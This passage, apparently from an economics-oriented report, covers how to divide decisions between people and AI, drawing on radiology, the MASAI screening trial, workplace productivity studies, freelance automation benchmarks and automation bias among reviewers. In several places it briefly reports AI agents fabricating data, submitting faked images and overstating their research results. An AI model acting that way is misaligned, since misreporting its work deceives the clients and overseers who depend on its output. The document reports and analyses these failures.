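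The radiologists' other mistake, which can make a decision worse, was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance of it at 50%. The AI then gives 30%. She raises her estimate because 30% is well above 10%. But the AI's figure is based on the same shadow, and if the AI usually gives more than 30% for shadows like this one, she should have lowered her estimate.

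The researchers sorted the radiologists' judgements by what this second mistake should do to them:

| Expected effect of seeing the AI's prediction | Share of judgements | Measured change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Unclear | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Harm | 23% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost nothing.

Agarwal and colleagues then used the data to calculate the best way to divide cases of one finding, airspace opacity, assuming each reading by a radiologist costs $10. If a missed case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost everything. If a missed case is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This would roughly halve the cost of their time and make the decisions more accurate. The researchers did not test this division on new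 cases.

The conclusion that people and AI should rarely work on the same case depends on the radiologists continuing to make these mistakes. They had seen only 50 practice examples, and months of feedback might have taught them to use the predictions better. The AI was an academic model from 2019. A current model could read both the X-ray and the clinical history, and would then have the information that made the radiologists worth consulting.

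### Choosing which cases to automate

A company can't test every possible way of dividing its cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a method that needs data from only one. The company shows people the AI's probability, x, that the answer is "true", and records how often they then decide correctly. This share is V(x). If the AI's probabilities are accurate, following the AI gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule is therefore:

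let the AI decide if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x), and otherwise ask a person.

In a test of this approach, members of the US public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, following it would have been right half the time, but people were right 62% of the time, so a person should decide. When it gave 81%, people were right 79% of the time, so the AI should decide. The boundaries were 33% and 69%, which left people with the statements in between, a little under half of the total.

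The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told. To check this, the researchers used results from the first 1,501 participants to predict how five designs would perform, then tested all five on 2,000 other people.

| Who decides | What people are told about each statement | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Nothing from the AI | 68.9% |
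| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Nothing specific to the statement | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

All five results were within 1.6 points of the predictions. The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. People who saw its probabilities and judged every statement themselves did slightly worse, and both versions of deferral did slightly better. Deferral also cut the human time spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20 or less, counting automated statements as zero seconds.

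When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. People were left with the statements where the AI's probability was close to 50%, which gives little information about the answer. The probability was informative on the other statements, but when people decided those themselves, they overruled it too often.

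They did so mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists had the opposite problem, possibly because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice.

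Showing the AI's probabilities is much more useful when a person has to make every decision, for example because the law requires it. In that case, it raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. A simple three-level signal worked just as well as exact percentages.

Deferral beat full automation by only 1.6 percentage points, and the gain is smaller with a better AI. The researchers repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. It got 86.4% of the statements right on its own. The best division would still send 13.9% of them to people, but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. If people saw the AI's probabilities and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

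These figures assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. They also come from amateurs who spent less than a minute on each statement, so specialists might add more. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### The MASAI trial

Researchers have tested a way of dividing cases in real breast cancer screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to this standard double reading or to a procedure in which AI helped decide how many radiologists would read each scan.

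*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read the scans with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For the 1% of scans with the highest risk, the radiologists were told to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the scan without them.

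The AI in MASAI never decided a case alone. MASAI used it to divide the radiologists' attention among cases, which is more cautious than deferral, and to advise them.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the final results on interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of these cancers in each group.

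| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' workload fell by 44%, about as expected if nine tenths of scans needed one reading instead of two. The share of women found to have cancer rose by 29%. False alarms hardly changed, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

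The result for interval cancers is less certain. The AI group had 12% fewer per woman screened, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more in exchange for the lower workload, so the trial met its main goal, but it did not show that AI reduces the number of cancers missed.

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, and here the difference was statistically significant. But it rose mainly because screening found 76 more cancers, while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The women were assigned at random, so the two groups probably started with similar numbers of cancers, and most of the 76 would probably not have come to light within two years under standard screening.

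Finding the extra cancers early could still save lives, because the next screening might have caught them at a later stage. But some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which is somewhat reassuring. The trial has not reported whether fewer women died.

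MASAI's results look better than those of the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing AI predictions. This could be because the mammography AI marked where to look as well as giving a score, or because the radiologists, most of whom read thousands of mammograms a year, used it for 20 months. The trial changed the number of readers, the risk information and the marks at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

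Another design has the AI read each scan separately from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design prevents radiologists from counting the same evidence twice in their first reading, but both still have to read every scan.

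Every group in MASAI had human readers, so the trial can't show whether having one radiologist read each lower-risk scan was worth the effort. In earlier studies of the same software, cited by Lång and colleagues, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that held in MASAI, about 34 to 44 of the 338 cancers had lower scores, and radiologists did some 48,000 readings to find them, a rough average of more than 1,000 per cancer.

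If the AI had cleared all those scans alone, screening would still have found around 300 cancers, more than the 262 under double reading, with a small fraction of the work. But it would have missed dozens of cancers that a radiologist could see. A programme could reduce that loss by letting the AI clear only the scans with the lowest scores, though no group in MASAI tested this either.

Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes similar gains elsewhere. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings. In Germany, it was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Those studies did not assign women at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gains.

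### What deferral requires

Deferral works only if the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. Statisticians call an AI calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In the 1,000-scan example, the AI was right on 98% of the scans it was confident about. If it were right on only 90% of them, deferral would get 900 scans right, the same as the doctor alone, and below 90% it would do worse.

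Poor calibration can often be fixed. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o's probabilities by comparing them with the known answers for about 42,000 statements. A legal department with a few hundred old contracts could make only a much cruder adjustment.

Calibration is also not enough to sort cases. About 65% of the statements in the fact-checking experiment were true, so an AI that gave every statement a 65% chance of being true would have been perfectly calibrated but could not have separated easy statements from hard ones.

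New cases also need to resemble the ones the AI was tested on. In MASAI, every mammogram came from one manufacturer's machines, and radiologists at a single centre read them all. A hospital with different machines would have to check that the risk scores still meant the same thing.

Some failures are obvious. Hernström and colleagues report that the software in MASAI could not process 342 of the scans, which went to standard reading. A confident mistake on an unfamiliar case is more dangerous. For example, software may classify an unusual contract as routine, so a lawyer never sees it.

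As a safeguard, people can check a random sample of the cases where the AI is confident. Suppose a hospital has 7,000 such scans and establishes the right answer for 350 of them. It should find about seven errors if the AI is 98% accurate, and about 35 if accuracy has dropped to 90%. This check would reveal a general decline, but it would probably miss a rare kind of error.

Finally, people have to stay good at judging the cases they receive, and neither main study tests this well. In the fact-checking experiment, each participant judged only eight statements under each design. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. About half of their sessions were therefore ordinary double reading without AI, which kept them in practice.

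A hospital that used deferral for every scan would take that practice away from its doctors and leave them with only the hard cases. They might improve by specialising, or they might tire and gradually lose skill. In the 1,000-scan example, if the doctor's accuracy on the unsure scans fell from 90% to 80%, deferral would get 926 right instead of 956 and lose half of its advantage over the AI alone.

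## How much do companies gain from AI assistance and from handing over whole tasks?

In most field studies, AI assistance makes people somewhat faster or their work somewhat better. The results of handing a whole task to an AI agent vary more. The company saves nearly all the human labour if the agent's work is usable, but the attempt may be wasted if it isn't. Most studies test only one of these arrangements, and they use different kinds of work, so it is hard to say which benefits companies more.

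### Support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. An AI read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool in phases, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with agents who didn't have it yet. Those with the tool resolved 15% more issues an hour. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the gain as about 14%, the figure from an earlier version of the study.

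Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most in speed and quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the AI did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The AI had learned from the company's past chats, so it could pass on to beginners some of what the best agents did.

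The best agents may also gain less because they use the suggestions less. In a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), support agents in the bottom fifth by customer rating followed the AI's suggestion 39% of the time, compared with 18% for those in the top fifth. Following fewer suggestions may be sensible if a good agent's own reply is usually better, but it limits how much a company can gain by giving the tool to its best staff.

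### Office workers

Unlike support agents, most office workers do a variety of tasks each day. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool built into the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. It could summarise email threads, draft replies and list what people had agreed in a meeting. The firms did not require anyone to use it.

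Over six months, workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those without it. They had previously averaged 11.7 hours a week. The saving is about 3% of a 40-hour week.

Many people hardly used the tool, so Dillon and colleagues also estimated how much time it saved regular users, those who used it in more than half of the weeks. They estimated a saving of 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the time spent on email. This assumes that regular users account for the whole difference between the two groups. If occasional users also saved some time, the true saving for regular users was smaller.

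*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues did, and somewhat faster, so the time they saved did not come from neglecting email. They also grouped their email into blocks, which gave regular users about four more hours a week of long uninterrupted periods. The report found weaker evidence that they finished documents 5% to 25% faster.

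Regular users spent as long in meetings as before, although people used Copilot most in meetings, and they did not write significantly more documents. Dillon and colleagues point out that a worker can change how she handles email on her own, but needs her colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. The median worker in the trial had only one close colleague with the tool, so the trial could not show what happens when a whole department has it.

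Copilot use varied greatly by employer. At one firm, workers with access used it in an average of 6% of weeks, and at another in 75%. The firm a person worked for explained about 26% of the variation in use, while their earlier working habits explained about 12%. Firms may have differed in their training or management, which the researchers could not observe.

Microsoft sells Copilot, and three of the four researchers worked there. The random assignment and automatic records of people's activity leave less room for bias than a survey would. But the researchers could not see the content of anyone's work, so they could not judge its quality. The trial also cannot show what the firms gained from the saved hours. In the O-ring examples, output rises because people spend their freed time on the remaining steps, but nobody measured whether the workers in this trial did so.

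### Product teams and programmers

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) did measure quality, in an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. They developed ideas for products the company needed, either alone or in pairs of one person from the commercial side and one from research and development. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs could use generative AI. The table shows how much better the other groups' proposals were than those of individuals without AI, in standard deviations.

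| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | +0.37 |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI did only slightly better on average than individuals with AI, although they produced more of the very best proposals. People working alone without AI tended to propose ideas typical of their own department, while those with AI proposed a more balanced mix. The AI seems to have supplied some of what a colleague from the other department would have contributed.

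The exercise lasted only a day, and judges rated proposals rather than finished products, so the result may not justify replacing pairs with individuals. In a real project, the second person may also have to build the product or persuade a department to support it.

In early 2025, METR found that AI assistance could slow experts down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

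These were experts working on familiar code, so the result fits the pattern among support agents, where the most experienced gained least. It also shows that people can be badly wrong about whether AI is saving them time, which is a problem for any study that relies on workers' own estimates.

METR repeated the trial with later tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both margins of error included no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers told METR they had left out some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. METR decided to redesign the experiment because it was becoming hard to find programmers willing to work without AI.

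### Assistance compared with delegation

These field studies compare people with AI to people without it. None had the AI do the same work alone, so they test for augmentation but not synergy, and they cannot show that assistance is better than full automation.

A 15% gain is also easier for full automation to match than it may sound. An agent who resolves 15% more issues an hour spends 13% less time on each one. A chatbot that resolved 13% of the issues without involving anyone would save agents the same amount of time, if those issues took as long as the others. But it would probably get the easy ones, which take less time, so it might have to resolve 20% or more. We can't tell from a study of suggested replies whether it could do that without annoying customers.

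Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct comparison in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They recorded 48 workers and several AI agents doing the same 16 tasks, which involved skills such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents finished 88% faster and cost 90% to 96% less, but their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data instead of admitting that they could not do something.

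Some of the workers used AI for particular steps and worked about 24% faster than people without it. Others had it do most of the task and worked about 18% slower, largely because they had to check and fix what it produced.

This is evidence for partial automation if the aim is to produce work of a human standard quickly, but it is weak because the workers chose how to use AI. Someone who is struggling with a task may be more likely to hand all of it over. The agents also dated from 2025, and better ones would leave less to fix. Agents working alone were far cheaper than any arrangement that involved a person, which favors them if a customer would accept the lower quality.

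### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can complete work that clients have paid for. It uses 240 projects, most bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, including architectural drawings, product designs, video games and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, any files needed and the result that a professional delivered. A typical project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few were much larger, so the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

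An agent receives the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that newer models did much better. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the new rates as 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

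Part of the improvement came from how the researchers ran the models. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, and the others up to $50. US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects. Even if it had failed the remaining 22, its success rate would have been 14.6%.

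Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so a rate of 16% probably understates what agents can do now. At that rate, would it pay a client to try an agent first and hire a freelancer if it failed? The client saves money on average if

p × H > A + R,

where p is the agent's chance of success, H the freelancer's price, A the cost of the agent's attempt and R the cost of reviewing it. The next table applies this to a project with the average price of $633.

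| Agent | Chance of success | Average saving on the freelancer (p × H) | Most the agent could spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 16.1% | $102 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |

If Fable 5 spent its whole allowance, the client would lose about $48 per project before paying anyone to review the work. The cheaper Opus 4.8 would roughly break even. The agents may have spent less than their allowance on many projects, so trying them first could already save money. The calculation also assumes that an agent is as likely to succeed on an expensive project as on a cheap one. That may be roughly right, because 新智元 reports that projects that take people longer were not reliably harder for the AI, unlike in programming.

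Reviewing an agent's work could easily cost more than running the agent. In OpenAI's study of professional tasks, reviewing an AI's attempt cost about 24% as much as having an expert do the work. At that ratio, even an agent that cost nothing to run would have to succeed on about one project in four to be worth trying. But some failures cost little to reject because they are obvious as soon as the client opens the file.

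The client cannot leave the review to another AI either. The Center for AI Safety tested automated judges that it had calibrated on older models. According to 新智元, the judges' estimates of the success rate were almost three times the real rate for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of an object, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape. So even where an agent can do a whole project, somebody usually has to check it, which makes this partial automation.

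The index also gives an agent no credit for partly finished work. An agent that completes nine tenths of an architectural drawing but gets the staircase wrong fails the project, even though a freelancer could perhaps correct the staircase in an hour. The 84% of projects on which Fable 5 failed may therefore include many that a person and an agent together would have completed much more cheaply than a person alone, but the automation rate doesn't show how many.

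Mazeika and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare their results with OpenAI's. In OpenAI's study, graders rated GPT-5's work at least as good as the expert's in 39% of comparisons. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of the freelance projects. OpenAI's tasks took an expert under seven hours on average and consisted largely of things like writing and searching the web. Mazeika and colleagues see OpenAI's results as a sign that AI could help people a great deal, and their own as a measure of whether it can do a project from beginning to end.

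Even if an AI passed every project in the index, it might still be unable to replace freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that required talking to the client, and in the projects they included, someone had already worked out what the client wanted and written it down. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the index and two similar tests. It concludes that high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

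### Office and research tasks given to agents

Epoch AI has tried to include more of this surrounding work by testing agents on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The agents have to find the relevant background and use the same tools as an employee. In an earlier attempt by Epoch researcher Anson Ho, AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

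If a model scores 65% on a task, an employee might add the missing requirements in ten minutes or have to start again, so the score doesn't measure how much work is left. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the next generation of models still did not meet the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch could not have handed over these tasks completely, but it could plausibly have saved time by having its staff finish what the models began. It would have to time its staff doing this to find out.

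*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on two research questions that other researchers had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a useful success rate, but the study shows that an agent can complete the technical steps of a research task without producing a result that an expert would accept. A researcher might still have found the engineering useful.

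Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a method for training AI that was as good as one people had recently developed. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether models can invent one.

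The models overstated their results in their reports. A manager who read only the report might have accepted a method with 2% of the benefit. The faked images in the freelance test are an example of the same problem. AI chains depend on a quick final check, and this problem makes that check less reliable.

Neither study included a group of researchers who worked with the agents, so neither shows whether partial automation would have done better. The tasks were also very hard, and an agent that cannot invent a new training method may still be able to write a weekly sales report.

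### What 58 companies told Anthropic

Companies have options between tools that suggest email replies and agents that do everything. The 58 US companies in Anthropic's November 2026 interviews about the use of Claude included manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and start-ups built around AI. The interviews covered automation that managers imposed, tools that employees built for themselves and jobs that companies redesigned.

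Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a detailed Chinese account, reports what interviewees said they had gained from many of the AI uses they described. Of these uses, 55% raised output or improved products, and 19% cut costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, mostly by relieving them of dull work. In 1% of cases, employees got more rest.

The last figure may be too low, because some employees hide the time they save. One executive found that staff did not want to reveal that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. A legal assistant whose AI-drafted letters impressed the firm's partners refused to explain how he wrote his prompts. A company may therefore miss some of the gain that its employees get from AI assistance.

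#### Automation from above

Managers who tried to automate a process from above often needed the cooperation of the experts who did the work. The experts had to write the instructions, design the workflow and judge the AI's output, and one of them compared helping to building their own coffin.

One company introduced an AI tool for approving documents, meant to double each reviewer's output. Some reviewers could finish a document in two minutes, but others still took more than ten. According to Huxiu, the managers found it hard to persuade people to accept twice the workload, and considered offering them gift cards. They had hoped to cut the next year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company had already made this cut.

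In this case the AI was apparently good enough to double the reviewers' output, and the obstacle was what people were willing to do. A company that removed the reviewers would not have this problem, which gives managers a reason, unrelated to the quality of the AI's work, to prefer full automation. However, nobody would then check the approvals.

#### Tools that employees build

Employees without technical training also used Claude to write software. A quality inspector at a chemical plant built a program to monitor filtration rates and learned from Claude that its language was called Python. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 80% of the roughly 100 programs described in the interviews automated something people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets. The other 20% replaced existing software.

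Some of these savings created work elsewhere. Heavy users sent colleagues long AI-written messages that took seconds to produce but many minutes to understand, and one user sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. A study that timed only the sender would record a large gain because it would leave out the reader's time. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment tool, but found that a ready-made one cost only $30 to $100 a month, and that a home-made one would need someone to maintain it.

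AI could easily translate the controls of an equipment manufacturer's products into ten languages, but the company dropped the idea because it had no support staff who spoke them. Fully automating the translation produced no gain because customers also needed support in those languages, which the company could not provide.

#### Reorganised jobs

The uses interviewees valued most tended to involve larger changes to jobs and workflows. At one construction company, for example, project managers used to phone every building site each morning and turn the answers into a daily report for clients. An AI agent took over both tasks, and the managers now use the time to talk to clients about more important problems.

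This is close to what Gans and Goldfarb's model predicts. The agent does two steps completely, and the managers spend the time they save on a step that probably matters more to the client. With a tool that only helped them write the report faster, the managers would still have had to make the calls.

Other companies combined jobs. Some had one person handle a software product from planning to testing, work that had previously required a product manager, a designer, a developer and a tester. Others had one employee find a customer, make the sale and look after the account. This removes handovers between specialists, which Demirer and colleagues treat as a cost of dividing work among people.

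Interviewees rated the value of their own projects, so the link between reorganisation and value calls for some caution. The METR trial showed how wrong such judgements can be. A manager who has spent months redesigning a department also has a reason to call the result a success. And companies probably reorganise most where they already expect the largest gain. Kellogg and Ramakrishnan, writing for MIT Sloan, advise companies to redesign only a few valuable workflows because each one needs a substantial investment. If companies follow this advice, redesigned workflows will look more valuable than others even if the redesign adds little.

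#### Hiring and layoffs

Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and fewer said it had led them to hire more. Only two described laying people off because AI had eliminated their jobs. Five had dismissed employees who firmly refused to use AI. According to Neely, most of the reduction in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

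Six start-ups estimated that without AI they would need four times as many staff on average, but such estimates are hard to check. A start-up that had to pay that many people might never have grown to its present size, in which case AI did not eliminate three quarters of its jobs.

Outside contractors lost work more visibly. Nine companies had cut contracts for services such as software development, customer support and legal work. A financial company dropped more than 100 overseas data and development contractors. An executive who had ended a contract with a foreign design firm said AI now did the work faster, better and more cheaply. Contractors may be easier to replace than employees because companies usually hire them for a defined task with a usable result, the kind of work an agent can take over. An employee's job includes many tasks, some of which still need a person.

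OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours than other projects. This does not show that total demand for freelancers rose, since clients may have stopped posting the smaller jobs that AI can do. Both companies also benefit if people believe that AI creates work for freelancers.

Anthropic has a similar stake in the results of its own interviews. As Faisal notes, it chose the companies to cover a wide range rather than to represent the economy, so the two-thirds figure cannot be applied to American companies in general. All of them were paying customers, so companies that had given up on AI or never bought it are missing. The interviews are more useful for showing how companies automate and what gets in the way. Wilmers and colleagues found that the main obstacle at Anthropic itself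 was the shortage of human attention.

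## Can people still catch the AI's errors?

Some people prefer partial automation because it keeps a person in charge, regardless of its effect on output. A lawyer who reads every contract before it goes out can correct a mistake, refuse to send the contract, or explain its terms to someone who complains. She may also know something about the supplier that the AI doesn't. A company that automates the whole task loses these benefits.

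This argument assumes that she will notice when something is wrong. She may not, because automation changes her daily work and how often errors occur.

### Bainbridge's objection

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants. Engineers who considered operators unreliable automated every task they could and left operators the rest. Operators mostly had to watch the machine and take over when it failed, and Bainbridge argued that automation left them badly prepared for both.

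An operator who controls a plant by hand knows its current state. Some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has only been watching has to act on much less information when an alarm goes off. The plant is also probably behaving strangely by then, so taking over requires more skill than usual from a person who has had less practice.

Monitoring the machine is also difficult, and Bainbridge called this kind of job "very boring but very responsible". The company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether it is working properly. A computer may weigh more factors, and weigh them faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

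An industrial control system can hide a fault by compensating for it until the plant is beyond control. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Generative AI's errors are often hard to notice, since an invented figure in a report looks just like a correct one.

Taking over from the AI is less of a problem in an office than in a cockpit, because a lawyer who finds a bad clause can spend the afternoon fixing it. But she still has to find the clause without an alarm to alert her.

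### Why checks fail

Reviewers can miss errors because their attention drops, they trust the AI too much, they lack time or they don't know enough. Knowing the cause helps in choosing a fix, since training, for example, won't help someone who has two minutes per document.

Attention drops when errors are rare. In experiments from around 1950 that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people lost attention after about half an hour of watching a display where very little happened. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit may not apply to reading contracts, which is more absorbing than watching a dial. But a reviewer who has approved 200 good contracts in a row probably reads the next one less carefully.

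Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag. A lawyer might accept a bad payment clause that the AI suggested, or overlook a missing liability clause because the AI did not mention it.

Laziness seems to be part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort. People who liked AI more also made fewer corrections.

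The evidence on lack of time is weaker. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, wrong advice from the AI led them to abandon a correct judgement. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. The 7% is a share of all assessments with AI, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate among those with wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent. It seemed to make the resulting estimates worse, but the researchers had too little data to test this properly.

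People may miss an AI's errors mainly because they lack independent knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

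| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well with good advice, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no reason to pay more for experienced radiologists. With bad advice, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but was still wrong more than half the time.

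The people who gain most from AI may also be the worst at noticing its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. When the AI's answers were biased, the less experienced doctors gained much less. AI chains run this risk if a lower-paid worker checks them instead of a specialist.

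### When a better AI makes up for worse checking

Even if people check less carefully as AI improves, fewer errors may get through. The number that remain depends on both the AI and the reviewer:

remaining errors = AI's error rate × share of errors that the reviewer misses.

The following figures are this report's own illustration.

| AI's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors that remain |
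|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% |
| 4% | 50% | 2% |
| 2% | 60% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 2% | None | 2% |

If an AI makes errors 5% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of them, errors remain in 2% of cases. An AI that makes errors 2% of the time leaves just as many without a reviewer. If the company switches to the better AI and the reviewer stops catching anything, the customer is no worse off, and the company could stop paying for the review.

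A small improvement in the AI is riskier. If its error rate falls only from 5% to 4%, more errors will remain than before if people go from catching 60% of them to catching less than 50%. Companies should worry most about inattention when a new version is slightly better but staff think it is much better.

The formula doesn't count correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. If the reviewer in the first row did this to 1% of the correct answers, almost 3% of the results would be wrong, and the better AI with no reviewer would make fewer errors. But some errors do more harm than others, so a reviewer who catches only the few that could bankrupt the company may still be worth paying.

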